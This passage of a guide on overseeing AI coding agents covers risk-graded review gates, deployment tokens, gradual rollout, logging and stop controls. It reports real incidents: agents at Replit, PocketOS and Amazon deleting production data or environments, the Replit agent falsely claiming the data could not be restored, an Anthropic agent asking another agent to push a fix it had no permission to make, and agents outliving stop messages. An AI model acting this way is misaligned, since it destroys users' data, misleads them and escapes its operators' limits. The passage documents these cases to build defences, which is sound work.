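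In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same 33,596 pull requests to find out whether security work gets more attention. They searched for security terms, read the 2,598 matches and confirmed that 1,293 were about security.

| Closed pull requests | Merged | Median time from opening to closing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, security | 61.5% | 3.92 hours |
| Agents, other | 77.3% | 0.11 hours (about 7 minutes) |
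| People, security, in some of the same projects | 79.2% | 7.00 hours |
| People, other, in some of the same projects | 83.5% | 4.41 hours |

Size explains most of the gap between the first two rows, so the gap overstates how much harder reviewers are on agents' security work. Siddiq and colleagues sorted the agents' pull requests by description length. People merged short and medium security changes about as often as others, but they merged only 53.4% of the long security changes, compared with 60.2% of other long changes. Long security changes also took a median of 16.5 hours to close, compared with 5.7 hours for other long ones, so people do seem to look more closely at large security changes.

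The seven-minute median may mostly reflect developers merging work they had just requested. OpenAI's Codex submitted almost two thirds of the sample, and its ordinary pull requests closed after a median of about a minute. One project supplied more than a quarter of the sample. The data end in the third quarter of 2025, before today's agents, and Siddiq and colleagues didn't check whether the merged changes were secure.

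More recent figures suggest that review isn't keeping up. addyo's *Agentic Code Review* reports data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers, published in March 2026. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%, and the median review took more than five times as long. The data come from working teams, not an experiment, so something other than AI may have caused part of the change.

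Agents' changes are sometimes less likely to be merged than people's. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at fixes for slow software and at other pull requests in the same projects. Of the changes that nobody else had approved, projects merged 61% of those by people, usually because people merged their own, but only 12% of those by agents. Many of these projects evidently asked for review by habit but had no gate to enforce it.

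There is less evidence on how well people review. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' code contained more needless repetition than people's code, yet reviewers felt better about approving it. At Bashi AI, one engineer told Manji they usually read "a good part of the diff" (the list of changed lines), "but not every line". Both engineers said their reviews were useful when they tested the change against something outside it, such as real data. One engineer caught a test that had passed in CI/CD by luck but failed in three of five runs on their own machine.

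### Gates graded by risk

If the shop's agents opened 60 pull requests a day and each took 15 minutes to review, an employee would need 15 hours a day to review them all. If only six affected logins, payments or prices, spending half an hour on each of those would take three hours. Krentsel and colleagues recommend matching review effort to risk, with more human attention for changes that are hard to undo or rest on uncertain assumptions.

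The shop could use these five levels:

| Change | How the gate recognises it | What it must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying the layout of code | The finished program is identical before and after | Conventional code confirms this, and nobody has to approve |
| Correcting a help page | Only text in the help folder changes, with no new links | One employee's approval |
| Fixing the discount | Checkout files change | Hidden tests, and approval by an employee who knows the prices |
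| Adding the password reset | Login, payment or customer-data files change | Hidden tests, static analysis, and approval by the named owner of those files |
| Changing the gate, the CI/CD settings or the agents' instructions | Those files or settings change | One employee makes the change and another approves it, and no agent can do either |

The reviewing agent reads every change from the second level up. It can object, which sends the change back, but its approval never counts.

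Conventional code has to choose the level from the files that change, since an agent might describe a new login rule as tidying. A change that affects several levels gets the strictest of them, and a file that nobody has classified gets the strictest level overall. This method can miss a risky change to a harmless-looking file that affects sensitive ones. For example, the login page may use a general date-comparison function to decide whether a reset link has expired. The shop should put shared functions like this on the same level as the most sensitive code that uses them.

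Limiting the size of pull requests would also help. The agents' security pull requests in Siddiq and colleagues' sample changed an average of 30 files and about 5,300 lines, which hardly anyone could read carefully in half an hour. The shop could reject any pull request over 400 lines and tell the agent to split it. But a series of small changes can add up to a harmful one, so the owner should also read the combined result.

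Anthropic uses grading on a much larger scale. Clinton says that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. The company sorts its code by risk and always requires human approval for some entire codebases. Elsewhere, agents can approve changes, but the company logs each approval with its reasons, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A new reviewing agent starts in a trial mode, where people approve its comments, and staff try to get malicious changes past it.

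Clinton estimates that the current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website, which is useful but would have let most of them through. Clinton also reports that the software company Intercom approves 19% of its pull requests automatically, and that it doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Other improvements at Intercom may have contributed to these results, and Anthropic sells the tools in question. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports less favorable results from another company, where AI-written code helped to roughly double merges on the busiest weekdays and incidents grew about in proportion.

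### Has human approval become a formality?

The main argument for keeping human approval is that somebody has to decide what the software should do. An agent can check that a shop's software applies a ten percent discount, but only the shop can decide what the discount should be. People are also accountable in a way that agents aren't. GitHub holds that the developer who presses "Merge" is still responsible.

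Human review gates sometimes stop agents. At Anthropic, an agent that investigates faults had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent over Slack to push a fix. Clinton reports that a human review gate caught the attempt.

Approvals can still be recorded after people have stopped reading the changes. Manji's agents submitted approvals in the technical lead's name. One of Manji's engineers said that approving a change again after a routine update took "close to zero effort". Approval fatigue similarly weakens the approval of single commands. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus, whom Manji cites, argues that inspection by agents will replace human code review altogether.

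The value of human review depends on the change. A reviewer adds almost nothing to a reliable automatic check of code layout, but may know something about order pricing or login rules that isn't in the repository. The long delays for large security changes suggest that people still take some reviews seriously. Requiring human approval for every change, as Apache Magpie does by refusing automatic merging, is feasible only while there are few enough changes for people to read.

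The shop can test how well its reviewers catch bad changes. Once a week, an employee adds a deliberately bad change to the queue, with a separate block that stops it from merging, and records whether the reviewing agent and the human reviewer each catch it. After ten weeks, a reviewer who caught eight out of ten could still have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so a precise figure would take much longer. But even the early results would reveal a reviewer who approves everything, and they would start to show how often the human reviewer misses what the agent missed (70% in the arithmetic above).

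## Deployment, rollback and logs

A merged change does not affect customers until somebody installs it on the production machines. Deployment authority is the power to do that. It often covers more than installing code, because whoever can log in to production can usually also change its settings and delete its data. Permission to write code lets an agent propose a change, and permission to merge lets somebody add it to the main code. Neither permission needs to include access to production.

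Review gates can't protect production from an agent that can access it directly. An agent with a production token can delete a database in a single request, without opening a pull request for anyone to review. So only the shop's release program holds that token, and the deployment agent has to send its requests to that program.

### Which actions the shop has to block in advance

An action is reversible if the shop can restore the earlier state at an acceptable cost.

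| Action | Can the shop undo it? | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a faulty version | Yes, by restoring the old one | Allows it, and watches the result |
| Changing a production setting | Yes, if it knows the old value | Allows it through the release program, which records the old value |
| Deleting customer records | Only from a copy | Delays the deletion and keeps backups elsewhere |
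| Leaking a token | Partly, since a new token doesn't bring back what a thief has taken | Keeps tokens away from agents |
| Leaking customers' addresses | No | Gives agents no access to them |

The harm from a faulty version grows with time, so the shop can limit it by noticing the fault quickly and rolling back. Blocking every release that might go wrong would mean blocking all of them. But an alarm comes too late for a leak of addresses, because the stranger already has them by the time it sounds. So the shop has to prevent irreversible actions, but it can often rely on detection and repair for reversible ones.

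A deletion may or may not be reversible. If a database marks records as deleted and erases them two days later, an employee who notices within those two days can restore them. A reversible failure can still do harm. If a shop's checkout fails for an hour, the shop loses an hour's sales, even if the repair is perfect.

### Replit's shared database

Software teams usually keep a test environment, with its own machines, tokens and data, apart from production. In July 2025, the coding service Replit didn't separate test databases from production ones. SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent. After nine days of work, the agent got empty results from some database queries and ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

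Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. SaaStr, whose demo app used real data, had assumed that the preview and the live app had separate databases.

SaaStr had also told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. These warnings were only text in the model's context, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The missing safeguard was a block on the agent's write access to the production database.

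The agent then said that nobody could restore the data, which was false. SaaStr calls this a lie, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data, so it may just have been wrong. Fortune (2025) reports that SaaStr's Jason Lemkin recovered the data manually. Teams that practise restoring their data don't have to rely on an agent to tell them whether it's possible.

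Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of the development and production databases. Replit's current documentation describes the first as for work in the editor and the second as for the published app. This separation would have prevented the deletion. Masad also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan, though SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

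### PocketOS and the token for web addresses

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent working in PocketOS's separate test environment deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do this, it used a token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it worked for everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider.

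Crane wrote the post before the outcome was clear. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning the rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery.

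Crane and Abdelwahab agree about what the agent did but disagree about Railway's design. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the option wasn't obvious when creating one. Crane also says the backups were in the deleted volume and disappeared with it. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, but even by his account, the customer couldn't see a usable backup after the deletion.

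A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it easy to undo. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume on its website, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume through the same gap on 13 April, and a Railway employee said in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the deletion was permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

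Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. That would help, but given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's paid testers approved, a person might well have confirmed this one. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A delay still works after a mistaken approval, if somebody notices the loss in time and the agent can't cancel the delay.

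### Amazon's outages

The Financial Times and Amazon gave different explanations for a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the newspaper's report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. Somebody had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and Amazon said the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters report that the region was in mainland China.

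Amazon's reply is the only first-hand account, but Amazon sells Kiro and so has a reason to defend it. The newspaper's sources were anonymous. Both explanations can be true. In its reply, Amazon doesn't say whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, and that choice could do damage only if Kiro's permissions allowed it. By Amazon's account, the missing safeguard was a correctly limited role. The company has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that one engineer could previously use that access alone.

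The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI. Amazon called the claim that the outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week of March 2026, according to Financial Times figures cited in Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). Amazon says that only one involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Tighter permissions for the tool wouldn't have helped, since a person made the mistake. Amazon says its systems let the error have a "broader impact than it should have".

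### Releasing to a few customers first

Gradual release limits the impact of a bad change, whoever caused it. The shop's release program sends 5% of customers to the new version and leaves the rest on the old one. If nothing goes wrong for two hours, it raises the share to 25%, and later to 100%.

The program also stops a release automatically under set conditions, such as at least a fifth of checkouts failing over four minutes. The deployment agent may stop a release early, but it can't change these conditions or continue a release after one is met. A deceived agent could therefore delay a good release, which is annoying but rarely serious.

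Error rates alone would miss some faults. If a discount is applied twice, the customer pays too little, but the order goes through without an error. To catch this, the shop also has to watch business figures, such as the average discount. Rare faults take longer to appear when only a small group of customers gets the new version. If a fault affects one checkout in 500 and the new version handles five checkouts a minute, the first failure will appear after 100 minutes on average.

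After an alarm, the program rolls back the release by restoring the previous version. This can fail if the new version has changed the data, for example by converting the customer database to a format the old version can't read. The shop should split such a change into two releases. The first adds the new format beside the old one, and the second removes the old format once the shop no longer expects to roll back. Before every release, the program also practises the rollback in the test environment. If the practice fails, the release doesn't start.

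Rollback restores programs but not lost records, so the shop needs backups as well. It keeps them in a separate account, where production can add a new backup but can't change or delete an earlier one. Neither the deployment agent nor the release program has a token for that account. An employee restores one backup a month on an isolated machine, because an untested backup may be useless.

### A faulty release at the shop

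Suppose the deployment agent asks to release the discount fix at 14:00. The fix has passed every check, but the invented test data contained no discount codes from before last year, and the new version crashes on them. The shop handles 100 checkouts a minute, and 40% of those on the new version fail.

1. At 14:00, the release program confirms that an employee approved this exact version and that the practice rollback worked. It then sends 5% of customers to the new version, which means five checkouts a minute.
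2. At 14:04, eight of the 20 checkouts on the new version have failed. This exceeds the limit of a fifth, so the alarm sounds and the rollback starts.
3. By 14:05, all customers are back on the old version. Two more checkouts failed in the last minute, which makes ten in total.
4. An employee finds in the log that the new version had marked ten discount codes as used before it crashed. The rollback didn't change that, so the employee reactivates the codes and writes to the ten customers.

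The table shows how many checkouts would have failed without each safeguard. It assumes that an employee would take 30 minutes to notice the fault without an alarm, and that a new fix would take an hour if the rollback didn't work.

| Missing safeguard | Calculation | Failed checkouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes × 2 | 10 |
| Gradual release | 5 minutes × 40 | 200 |
| Automatic stop | 31 minutes × 2 | 62 |
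| Working rollback | 64 minutes × 2 | 128 |
| All three | 90 minutes × 40 | 3,600 |

The figure of 200 makes a full release look somewhat worse than it has to be. With every customer on the new version, the first 20 checkouts would happen within 12 seconds. An alarm that counted checkouts instead of minutes could have started the rollback then, limiting the total to about 48 failures. Gradual release helps most when a fault takes time to detect or the rollback is slow.

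The backups weren't needed this time because the database still held every record, but they would have been if the new version had deleted the old codes. The employee needed the log to know which ten customers to write to, although it hadn't prevented any failures.

### What the logs must contain

To reconstruct what an agent did, the shop needs more than a list of commands.

| Log entry | Question it answers |
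|---|---|
| A request number, and the employee or standing rule behind it | Who wanted this? |
| The agent's identity, model, harness version and instructions | What was running? |
| Everything the agent read, with its source | What could have misled it? |
| Each tool call, with its exact arguments and result | What did it do? |
| An identifier for the token, but never the token itself | What gave it access? |
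| Each approval, with the person and the exact version | Who agreed? |

Conventional code should assign the request number when a job starts, and the harness and the release program should add it to every entry. The employee can then trace the ten failed checkouts back through the release and the pull request to the customer's first complaint. This tracing fails if an agent uses a person's account, as at Bashi AI.

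An agent's explanation can't replace a log. Replit's agent was wrong about the backups. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and it listed the rules it had broken. The model wrote this list, which Crane calls a confession, afterwards in answer to a question, so it may not describe what led to the deletion. A log can record what the model had read and which token it used, though not the model's reasons.

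Agents must not be able to change the logs. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an update agent with permission to write to files anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The shop should therefore have the harness, the proxies and the release program write the log entries, as the firewall in GitHub's design does for blocked connections. These programs should send the entries to a log in a separate account, with permission to add entries but not edit them.

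Complete logs contain source code and customers' words, so they are themselves private data. The shop has to limit who can read them, decide how long to keep them, and check that they are usable. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes advice to US agencies that centers on whether they can use their logs during an attack. To test this, an employee could pick a release at random once a month and try to trace it back to the original request.

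A person or program also has to watch the logs as they arrive. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems for this during tests, because there is so much data. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports his statement and notes that new federal guidance warns against relying only on AI monitors. The shop produces much less data. A few fixed alarms would cover its most serious cases, such as any attempt to delete a backup or use a token from an unexpected machine.

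### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

Johnson covers the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which deals mainly with training and evaluating agents. Several of its practices also apply easily to software pipelines run by agents. Organizations should write down in advance how they will respond to particular scenarios, automate those responses where they can, and build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. They should also define incident severity and give outsiders a way to report incidents.

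The agencies also define a near-miss as an event in which no incident occurred but the risk of one was foreseeable or imminent. If the shop's coding agent tries to delete a backup and fails, the shop should still investigate, because the next attempt may succeed.

Telling an agent to stop is not enough, since it may ignore the message or have started other programs that keep running. The shop needs a stop control that works without the agent's cooperation:

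1. The harness stops calling the model, and the control pauses the whole sandbox, including every program the agent started. An employee copies its contents as evidence before discarding it.
2. The service that issued the agent's tokens cancels them and refuses to renew them. Shutting down the sandbox wouldn't disable a copy that the agent had sent elsewhere.
3. The control cancels the agent's staged writes and any jobs it has scheduled.
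4. An employee checks the places where the agent could have left instructions, such as saved notes and tasks for other agents.

Stopping in the middle of a job can also cause damage. If the deployment agent carried out a release itself and stopped halfway, some machines might run the new version and others the old one. In the shop, the release program carries out the release, so it can roll back even after the agent has stopped.

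The control should also be able to stop one agent at a time. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that organizations that can't tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more of their systems than they need to. With separate identities and sandboxes, the shop can stop the coding agent while the triage agent keeps sorting reports. If the log doesn't show whether the problem has spread, stopping all four agents is safer, and the checkout can run without them.

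Johnson reports that the federal guidance calls for executives who have been informed of the risks to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This makes sense for restarts at the shop too. The owner should learn what went wrong and what has changed before the agent gets new tokens. A stop shouldn't wait for the owner, because losing a few hours of work to a needless stop is better than risking the customer records with a late one. Any employee on duty should be able to use the control.

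NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend drills. Every few months, the shop could start a harmless job, have an employee stop it without warning, and measure how long the agent's tokens keep working. If a token still works an hour later, the shop can fix the problem before it contributes to an incident.
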